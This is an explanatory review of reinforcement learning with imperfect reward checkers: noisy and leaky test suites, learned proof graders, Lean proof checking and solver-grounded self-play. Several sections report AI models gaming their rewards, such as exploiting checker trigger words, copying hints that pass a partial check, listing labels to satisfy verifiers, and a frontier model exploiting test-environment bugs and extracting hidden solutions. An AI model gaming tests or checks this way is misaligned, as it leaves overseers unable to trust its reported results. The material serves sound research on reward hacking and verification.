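One version of TIR-Judge first learned from about 10,000 worked judgments by a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Another version, TIR-Judge-Zero, trained without a teacher model. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it wrote four judgments for each training example. A program discarded those with a wrong verdict, faulty code or bad formatting, and kept at most one per example, favouring short ones. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the remaining judgments and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

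The first round of reinforcement learning raised accuracy substantially, and further cycles raised it again. Fine-tuning on the selected judgments without reinforcement learning brought only modest gains. When choosing between two answers on PPE Correctness, the teacher-free judge beat the taught one 76.3% to 71.3% with 4 billion parameters and 75.7% to 73.0% with 8 billion. The teacher-free judges were ahead on about half of the six benchmarks.

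The judge can therefore improve without imitating a stronger model, but not from its own verdicts alone. In every round, human preferences and known answers determined which judgments earned a reward. The experiment covers only two cycles after the first round, too few to show where improvement would stop.

The interpreter also has less control over the verdict here than in Absolute Zero, where fixed code compares each answer with the true output. TIR-Judge chooses what to test and how to interpret the result, so if it writes code that counts the wrong letter, Python will return the wrong count.

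Xu and colleagues tested whether the judge could improve another model's results by choosing among that model's answers. On competition mathematics and difficult coding problems, the judge's choices were 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points more accurate than those of RRM, a text-only judge. The answering models did not train on the judge's verdicts, so they could not learn which mistakes its code misses.

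## Faulty tests and how much error a reward can bear

A wrong program earns the full reward if it works on every input the tests cover. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for coding models, in which 25% to 28.5% of the examined tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance when the expected output is wrong.

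Training can tolerate a surprising amount of reward error if the errors are random, but much less if the model can learn what triggers them.

### The threshold at zero

Rad and colleagues derived how a noisy reward changes a model over the course of training. The simplest version of their theory divides a model's answers to one problem into correct and wrong, and follows the wrong share, *p*, over training time *t*:

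dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and *J* is the scorer's discrimination, its true-positive rate (TPR) minus its false-positive rate (FPR). The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, depends on *a*, the share of all answers that the scorer accepts:

σ = √(a(1 − a)), where a = TPR − J × p

Only *J* can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of training. If *J* is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If *J* is zero, the share drifts randomly because of sampling. If *J* is negative, the share grows until nearly every answer is wrong.

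Suppose a model gets a problem wrong 80% of the time. A noisy test suite accepts 90% of its correct programs and 50% of its wrong ones, so *J* is 0.40. The suite accepts 0.90 − 0.40 × 0.8 = 58% of all programs, which makes σ about 0.49. The share of wrong programs then falls at a rate of 0.40/0.49 × 0.8² × 0.2², or about 0.021η.

By comparison, the self-judge from the hidden-answer audit had fallen to a discrimination of 0.06 by the time it accepted 94% of answers. With σ at about 0.24, the wrong share falls at a rate of 0.0065η. The last column of the table comes from integrating the equation with both error rates fixed.

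| Scorer | J | Answers accepted at the start | Initial fall in the wrong share | Time to go from 80% wrong to 20%, relative to a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 1.00 | 20% | 0.064η | 1 |
| Noisy test suite | 0.40 | 58% | 0.021η | 2.4 |
| Weakened self-judge | 0.06 | 94% | 0.0065η | 7.2 |

According to the equation, even the weakened self-judge eventually teaches the model to answer correctly. It does better than expected from its *J* because dividing by σ amplifies the few rejections. But the equation assumes very large groups. With eight answers per group and a 94% acceptance rate, the judge would accept all eight 61% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

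A penalty for moving away from the base model makes the threshold less sharp. The share of wrong answers then settles at an intermediate level instead of going to 0 or 1. This level is below the base model's if *J* is positive and above it if *J* is negative. The penalty can therefore prevent total collapse, but it can't make a misleading reward improve the model.

### Experiments with random errors

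To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random, with a different pair of error rates in each condition. The base model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
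| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Training changed direction at a *J* of zero, as predicted. The two conditions with a *J* of 0.3 gave different results because their σ differs. At the base model's accuracy, the equation gives a push more than twice as strong when the scorer rejects most correct programs as when it accepts most wrong ones.

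The theory also predicts that every positive *J* leads to the same final accuracy, only at different speeds. The experiment doesn't settle this, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the accuracies were still far apart.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates in the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and scored it by the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems. The model scored 0.487 before training and peaked at an average of 0.900 with error-free rewards. It peaked at 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, and at 0.781 with both at 50%. The highest score, 0.906, came with 15% false positives and 5% false negatives, but they used a single random seed for the 25 combinations, so small differences mean little.

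The improvement at 50%, where *J* is zero, may be compatible with the threshold because the model could still learn to finish its answers and present them properly. The program also deducted 0.25 from any answer without a block of code, and the added errors did not affect this penalty.

A second experiment reversed all the verdicts in a group together, using three to six seeds for each error rate. The average peak was 0.896 when 20% of groups were reversed, 0.880 at 30%, 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. The last figure is far below the grid's 0.781, although *J* is zero in both. At that setting in the grid, half the groups had identical test rewards, which taught the model nothing about correctness, and only a quarter had reversed rewards, compared with half in the second experiment. Two scorers with the same *J* can therefore train a model differently, though the grid's figure comes from one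 seed.

Plesner and colleagues sampled new random errors each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that passed by luck was no more likely than any other wrong program to pass the next time. By contrast, a real test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time.

### Why discrimination drifts

The equation predicts a good final outcome for any positive *J*, provided *J* stays positive. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may change as the model and the scorer change, in which case the equation gives only the direction of change at each moment. Their experiments kept the rates fixed.

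A false-positive rate depends on the model as well as the scorer, because it is an average over the wrong answers the model currently writes, and training changes those answers.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a task. Twenty are correct and pass the tests, eight are wrong but also pass, and 72 are wrong and fail. Eight of the 80 wrong programs pass, so the false-positive rate is 10% and *J* is 0.90. The tests give the same reward to all 28 programs that pass. If training makes the correct and wrong ones more common in proportion and eliminates the 72 failures, accuracy stops at 20/28, or 71%. Every remaining wrong program passes, so *J* has fallen to zero although the tests are the same. If *J* had stayed at 0.90, accuracy would have approached 100%.

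In the hidden-answer audit, the same kind of shift weakened even a frozen copy of the self-judge. When the self-judge trains along with the model, each update also modifies the weights that produce its verdicts, so its standards may change while the model is learning to meet them.

A checker's rule doesn't change during training. If someone finds a gap in a test suite and adds a test for it, the gap stays closed. Until then, the model may learn to exploit the gap on every problem where it works.

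Keeping a language-model judge separate from the model in training isn't enough to prevent this drift. Plesner and colleagues replaced the test runs with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a smaller share of what the 4B judge accepted was correct. Each of these figures comes from one run.

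### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific flaws in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors in the checker slowed training but barely changed the final accuracy.

Systematic rejections of correct answers also mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

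Systematic false positives did more damage. In one version, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stalled because almost all answers earned the same reward.

In another version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the models put the word before otherwise sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. With "python", they began writing code they couldn't run and inventing its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Across a larger set of trigger phrases, training tended to collapse when a phrase was common at the start of training and the answers containing it were worse than average.

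The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the models ended up less accurate, apparently because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how far a checker's discrimination between right and wrong answers can fall under a fixed rule. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong digits before them, so copying the hint always passed.

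The team first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that passed the checker and 40% wrong answers that failed. If the model reproduced this mixture, *J* started at about 0.57, well above the threshold. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, and *J* had fallen to about 0.006. In the earlier example with 100 programs, accuracy rose to 71% because the correct programs and the accepted errors grew in proportion. Here the accepted errors displaced the correct answers, probably because copying a hint is easier to learn than applying the rules.

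### Leaky tests on ordinary programming tasks

Moya et al. and Egashira et al. planted flaws that a model could exploit everywhere with a single habit. Zhang instead studied the flaws already in MBPP's tests, and chose the main analysis and its success criterion before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks in two groups of runs, with five seeds per group and 400 steps per run. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one group and from a later set of about 105 extra tests per task in the other. Zhang then used extra tests to score both groups on 292 tasks not used in training.

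The leaky tests raised the reward on training tasks by 8.37 percentage points. Models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out tasks than those trained with the leaky tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

About 15% of the programs rewarded by the original tests failed the extra ones, and this share was roughly the same at the beginning and end of training. The untrained models were already producing the same kinds of wrong output, so the inflated reward doesn't mean that the models learned to cheat. An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones found that 48% were wrong. For the rest, the evidence pointed to other causes, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or an input that the task did not allow.

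Natural gaps may be harder to exploit because they differ from task to task. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so the model had no single trick to repeat. Zhang also ran 800-step versions with two other small models and found no growth in the share of groups where only wrong programs earned the reward. However, one of these comparisons could have missed a moderate increase.

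The held-out result offers only limited reassurance. Training raised held-out accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the typical gain. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. A more capable model has more ways to pass a test, especially when it can change the environment where the test runs.

### Frontier models that pass without doing the task

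METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

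That evaluation doesn't show which rewards taught the model to cheat. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) connect a simpler shortcut to training in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They asked models to find a general rule behind labelled examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". GPT-5 and other models trained with automatically checked rewards often listed the label of each example instead, which satisfied a checker that only compared labels. Models without such training did not do this. In controlled training runs, the label-only checker produced the shortcut, and it was eliminated by a stricter checker that also required the answer to work on logically equivalent versions of the problem.

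Such behaviour is now much rarer in some models than in others. On a benchmark of 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Models from several other developers did so more than 10% of the time.

### What "reliable" has to mean

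An outside signal is reliable in training only if its discrimination stays well above zero on the answers the model writes as training proceeds. A low error rate on the base model's answers can't guarantee this, and neither can a rising reward or any other record the checker itself produces.

Moya and colleagues prove this last point by comparing two situations in which the checker gives exactly the same verdicts. In one, every answer it accepts is correct, while in the other, some are wrong. The rewards and updates are the same in both, so no monitor that relies only on the training record can tell them apart. Detecting the errors requires separate information about correctness, such as a person's review or a more thorough test.

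A modest amount of this information can be enough. In the digit experiment, the team audited accepted answers and adjusted the updates to make the errors they found less likely. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every tenth step recovered most of the loss where accuracy had levelled off, but they had to do it every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

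Some gaps in the tests can be found before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes probing the checker for wrong answers it accepts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The tasks with the most false positives in these samples tended to be the ones where training later rewarded the most false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half the false positives. But sampling the untrained model can reveal only errors it already makes, so catching a shortcut that emerges during training would require auditing the model's answers again at that stage.

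## Proof checkers and learned proof graders: AlphaProof and DeepSeekMath-V2

A mathematical proof covers every case, not just the tested ones, so a proof checker's verdict is about as reliable as a training reward can be. But a checker accepts only formal language, and people write nearly all mathematics in ordinary language. Google DeepMind translated problems into formal language so it could use a checker. DeepSeek kept to ordinary language and trained a language model to grade the proofs.

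### Proof search in Lean

In Lean, the user writes a formal statement and then a series of commands, called tactics, that reduce it to simpler goals. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one tactic writes the numbers as k + k and m + m, so the goal becomes finding a number whose double is (k + k) + (m + m). The next tactic supplies k + m, and the last has Lean confirm by algebra that this works. If the user supplies k × m instead, the algebra fails and Lean displays the remaining goal. Lean accepts the proof only when no goals remain.

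*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats this process as a game. Its design follows AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Lean's goals serve as board positions and tactics serve as moves. A neural network suggests tactics for the current goal and estimates how promising the position is. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and concentrates on the most promising branches. When the search completes a proof, the network trains on the steps that worked, which improves its later suggestions.

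This training needs far more formal problems than people have written, so Hubert and colleagues had a version of Google's Gemini model translate about one million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million Lean statements. The translator succeeded on its first attempt only 60% of the time, so many of the statements probably differ in meaning from the original problems.

These translation errors do little harm in training. A mistranslated statement is still a definite mathematical claim, and Lean can correctly check AlphaProof's proof or disproof of it. A bad translation can waste practice, as can the pointless programs that Absolute Zero may write, but it doesn't make the reward wrong.

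If a problem is so hard that no search finds a proof, the network has nothing to learn from. AlphaProof then generates many variants of the problem, trains on the ones it can solve, and returns to the original. If the problem is to prove that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, for example, easier variants might be to prove that it is divisible by 2 or by 3. This resembles test-time training by majority vote, except that a popular wrong answer gets no reward, because Lean rejects it.

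### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

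AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Its training on variants continued during the contest. Pass@k tests could show whether this training taught the network anything new or only made rare successes more frequent.

People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A faulty translation only produces a different exercise in training, but in a contest it would lead to a valid proof of the wrong problem.

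### Teaching a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that writes rigorous proofs in ordinary language. Rewarding correct final answers was not enough, because it leaves the reasoning unchecked and many problems require a proof and have no final answer.

DeepSeekMath-V2 collected 17,503 problems from the contest site Art of Problem Solving and had one of DeepSeek's models write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. DeepSeek used these scores to train a grader, which reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives a score. The grader received a higher reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

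A grader could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it invented the flaws it listed. The experts therefore also scored the grader's written analyses, and the team trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The team then trained the first grader again, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's score.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier used to measure this quality had also been part of the reward, so the figures may overstate the improvement. However, its standards came from experts, unlike those of the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding.

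### A reward for admitting mistakes

The next step was to train a prover, the model that writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that when a prover wrote and assessed a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

R = F × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m]

Here *s* is the grader's score for the proof, *s′* is the prover's score for its own proof, and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for the prover's written self-assessment. *F* is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. The table gives the reward for a correctly formatted response when *m* is 1.

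| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that writes a failed proof and correctly reports the failure earns a reward of 0.24, while one that claims the failed proof is correct earns nothing. A proof with small errors earns more than 0.24 even if the prover overrates it, so the prover has no incentive to write bad proofs and report them as bad. Its best strategy is to find and fix its own mistakes before answering.

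However, the honesty reward measures how well the prover's assessment agrees with the grader's score, and that score can be wrong. If both the prover and the grader miss the same fatal error, the proof still receives the full 1.00.

### Replacing the experts

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler, and the grader needed new examples to learn to detect them. At first, experts labelled the new proofs with help from the grader, which analysed each proof several times to point out possible flaws. Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling.

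The program collects many independent analyses of each proof. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and a majority of those checks decides whether the analysis is valid. If enough analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score. If the checks confirm no reported flaw, it receives a score of 1. The remaining proofs go to an expert or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

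| Stage | Who supplies the verdict |
|---|---|
| First scores for proofs | Experts |
| Scores for the grader's analyses | Experts |
| Labels for new proofs, earlier rounds | Experts, helped by the grader |
| Labels for new proofs, last two rounds | The grader and the meta-verifier |
| Reward for the prover, every round | The grader and the meta-verifier |
| Marks for the final competition proofs | Experts |

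The last two rounds were therefore self-judged, although the grader had learned its standards from experts. In each round, the prover also starts from the grader's weights, and from the second round onwards the grader starts from a model that combines proving and grading skills. This shared origin is a risk because Lu and colleagues found that verifiers were lenient towards solutions resembling their own.

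Repeated grading helps catch flaws that the grader detects only some of the time. Suppose it detects a particular flaw in 20% of its analyses, and one confirmed report is enough to lower the score. Sixteen independent analyses then have a 97% chance of catching the flaw. If the grader detects it only 1% of the time, the chance is 15%. If it never does, more analyses don't help, and the program labels the flawed proof correct. The next grader trains on that label and learns to accept proofs of that kind.

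Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give a rate of agreement. They also didn't repeat the last two rounds with expert labels, so the effect of removing the experts is unknown.

### How well the grader worked

The competition results suggest that the grader was accurate on contest mathematics. For each problem, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts marked the highest-scoring proof.

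The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal performances. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the 20 problems it fully solved across the three contests had each passed all 64 checks. On the problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof.

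In a comparison on 91 of the team's own problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own grader marked the proofs, and its prover had been trained to score well with that grader. The results on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, are much better evidence because experts marked the proofs. On the easier half, DeepSeekMath-V2 outperformed the version of Google's Deep Think that had won IMO gold, and on the harder half it was competitive with that version.

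Contest problems have known solutions and fairly short proofs, which helps experts find errors the grader missed. Both the experts and the grader may miss an error in a long research proof. The grader receives only the problem and the proof to be graded, whereas one trained with reference solutions could also learn from a known proof.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean does not share the prover's blind spots, but it accepts whatever statement it receives. The theorem that there are infinitely many primes says that for every whole number *n* there is a larger prime. In Lean, this is

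`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p`

which reads "for every n there is a p that is greater than n and prime". A translator might write an arrow for the "and":

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p`

This reads "for every n there is a p such that, if p is greater than n, then p is prime". Choosing p = 0 proves it, because 0 is never greater than *n* and so the condition never applies. Lean would accept this proof, although it shows nothing about primes. The same mistake would make the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, just as easy to "prove".

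Practising on a mistranslated statement would do AlphaProof little harm. A loop that rewarded one model for both translating and proving would be more dangerous, because the model could easily earn the reward through careless translations.

Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof.

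This would also be a problem in training if a loop translated each written proof into Lean and rewarded the writer whenever Lean accepted the translation. The faulty proof would earn full reward because the translator had repaired it. Lean would be correct to accept the formal proof, but the result would be a false positive for the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a major result. In September 2026, OpenAI published a written proof, with a Lean version, that smooth fluid motion can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations. For one estimate, the written proof requires bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires bounds on five and reaches its conclusion differently. The theorem and the written proof may both be correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan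 Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can always solve. The result covers all possible texts, so it does not predict how often translations fail in practice.

### Machine-checked results in late 2026

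The Navier–Stokes agents reached their proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the finished proof into Lean and checking it, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI followed the same order with the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how long waves can stay sharply focused. РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* reports that OpenAI's models completed the proof on October 18 and that a Lean version followed the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around, in every dimension. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts from this release "raw research data", which outside experts still have to turn into understanding.

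On December 2, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that the Lean version of the proof has 3,640 lines and that two other checking programs also accepted the main theorems.

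The exact wording of the formal statement was crucial because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. Proving a Lean statement about Banach spaces would only have confirmed an old result. Anthropic warns in its own files that no automatic check establishes that the formal statement matches the famous question. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) expanded every definition in the statement and found that it does concern Hilbert spaces. The audit also rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three checkers.

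A checked proof doesn't show where earlier work went wrong. In 2023, Per Enflo and C. W. Neville posted manuscripts that reached the opposite conclusion. Claude's counterexample means those arguments must contain errors, but according to CafeF, the paper does not identify them.

Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which was a safeguard against a faulty one. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof developed with Claude on November 20, and the next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's version. With an established statement, people can examine the question once, before anyone has a proof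 to defend.

A Lean certificate can also cover less than the accompanying papers. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that is continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, which that check did not cover.

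### What trained the 2026 models

None of this shows that Lean trained the models that found the proofs, because checking a finished proof affects only what people can conclude about it. In AlphaProof, by contrast, the result of Lean's check determines the reward and so changes the network's weights.

A checker can also guide a model's work without changing its weights. Claude put the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, proving about 30,300 intermediate theorems on the way, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Lean's error messages presumably showed the agents which steps needed more work.

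The companies have described how they ran these models in more detail than how they trained them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which introduced a large set of results in October, includes summaries of the model's reasoning but does not describe the rewards used in training. It says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI said its agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* reports that OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from two other researchers' use of its products had helped improve its models.

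An earlier OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO in ordinary language and without tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), its developers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, and said the model had received very little olympiad-specific training. They did not say how they judged proofs during training. They could have used a learned grader like DeepSeek's, answer keys, a formal checker or some mixture, and the method could have been different for the 2026 models.

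Anthropic's account of the invariant subspace proof likewise describes how the proof was found. Claude started from an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker version of the problem, which it read on November 5, and had a proof by November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument. The proof is strong evidence of what the model can do, but it does not show whether a checker, a learned grader or people supplied the training rewards that made it possible.

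## Simulators, games and optimisation solvers

An optimisation solver is a program that finds the best choice of quantities within stated limits. Given equations for a factory's profits and resources, it returns the most profitable plan and can guarantee that no other plan within those limits earns more. Someone first has to turn a description in words into equations. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this. Its system, OPT-Zero, works much like Absolute Zero, with the commercial solver Gurobi supplying the answers.

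### How OPT-Zero scores an answer

One model plays two roles. The Proposer writes a problem as a story, as equations and as code that calls Gurobi. The Solver is given only the story and writes the equations and code itself.

An early problem in the training run concerned a company with two products. Each unit of A earns $5 and needs 2 units of raw material and 4 hours of labour. Each unit of B earns $4 and needs 3 units of material and 2 hours. The company has 120 units of material and 100 hours. If *a* and *b* are the amounts produced, the task is to

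maximise 5a + 4b, subject to 2a + 3b ≤ 120, 4a + 2b ≤ 100, and a, b ≥ 0

The best plan uses up both resources, with a = 7.5 and b = 35, and earns $177.50. Gurobi computes this value from the Proposer's equations, and it becomes the reference for marking the Solver:

Solver reward = 0.4 × equation score + 0.6 × code score

Each score is 1 if the optimal value is within 1% of the reference and 0.3 if there is an optimum but its value is wrong. Earlier failures score less, and code that crashes gets 0.1.

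| Solver's answer | Optimal value | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct equations and code | $177.50 | 1.00 |
| Correct equations, but the code crashes | $177.50 from the equations only | 0.46 |
| Labour limit missing from both | $300 | 0.30 |
| Correct, but only whole units allowed | $176 | 1.00 |

The Proposer gets no reward for equations that contradict each other or let the objective improve without limit. Otherwise, its reward depends on whether its own code reproduces the value Gurobi computes, and on a structure score, which measures how many variables and constraints the problem has and how closely they are connected. The targets for this score are based on the problems that the Solver currently gets right about half the time, so they change during training.

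In each of 15 rounds, the program trains the Proposer, has it write new problems, and lets the Solver attempt each one eight times. It keeps the problems that the Solver gets right at least once but not every time, and trains the Solver mainly on the harder ones.

### What the solver can and cannot certify

Gurobi certifies that a set of equations has a solution and that the reported value is the best possible. It does not check whether the equations match the story. If the Proposer's equations gave product A 2 hours of labour instead of 4, Gurobi would report $250, the correct optimum for those equations. A Solver that read the story properly would answer $177.50 and be marked wrong.

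Formal statements in Lean can also fail to match the problems they are meant to express. A mismatch does more harm in OPT-Zero than in AlphaProof's training, because OPT-Zero's Solver is given the story but rewarded according to the equations.

Dropping problems that the Solver never gets right removes some of these mismatches. But the Proposer and Solver share the same weights, so the Solver may repeat the Proposer's mistake and be rewarded for it. Jiang and colleagues report that all eight attempts failed on 55.7% of the valid problems, although one of their tables gives 32.3%. They do not say how many of these problems were too hard and how many had a faulty story.

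A matching value also doesn't prove that the Solver's equations are right. In one of the last problems, the Solver must find the cheapest mix of nine kinds of hackathon project under ten constraints. Three constraints require at least one project from a group, and the other seven are upper limits. Taking the cheapest project from each group costs 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and stays well within every upper limit, so a Solver that ignored all seven limits would get the right value and full marks. The structure score still counts those limits and can therefore reward the Proposer for complexity that has no effect on the answer.

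### Results and ablations

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and tested it on six problem sets written by other people. The table gives the average accuracy, with each set weighted equally.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56.2% |
| Full OPT-Zero | 81.6% |
| Yes-or-no reward for the Proposer | 76.7% |
| No training of the Proposer | 75.1% |
| No store of earlier problems | 72.9% |
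| No training of the Solver | 69.1% |
| Yes-or-no reward for the Solver | 68.0% |

Replacing the Solver's graded reward with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else removed more than half the gain, leaving a result no better than with an untrained Solver. This is probably because the graded reward still favours equations that Gurobi can solve, even when all eight attempts fail. Programs determine all the grades, so the ablation shows the value of a more detailed outside signal. No run replaced Gurobi's values with the model's own votes, a comparison that would have measured how much the outside signal itself contributes.

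Some of the gain probably comes from making better use of existing ability. The untrained model reached 71.2% with a prompting procedure that calls it about eight times per problem. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 13.8% to 80.8%, nearly matching the larger model, which suggests that its main problem had been writing usable code.

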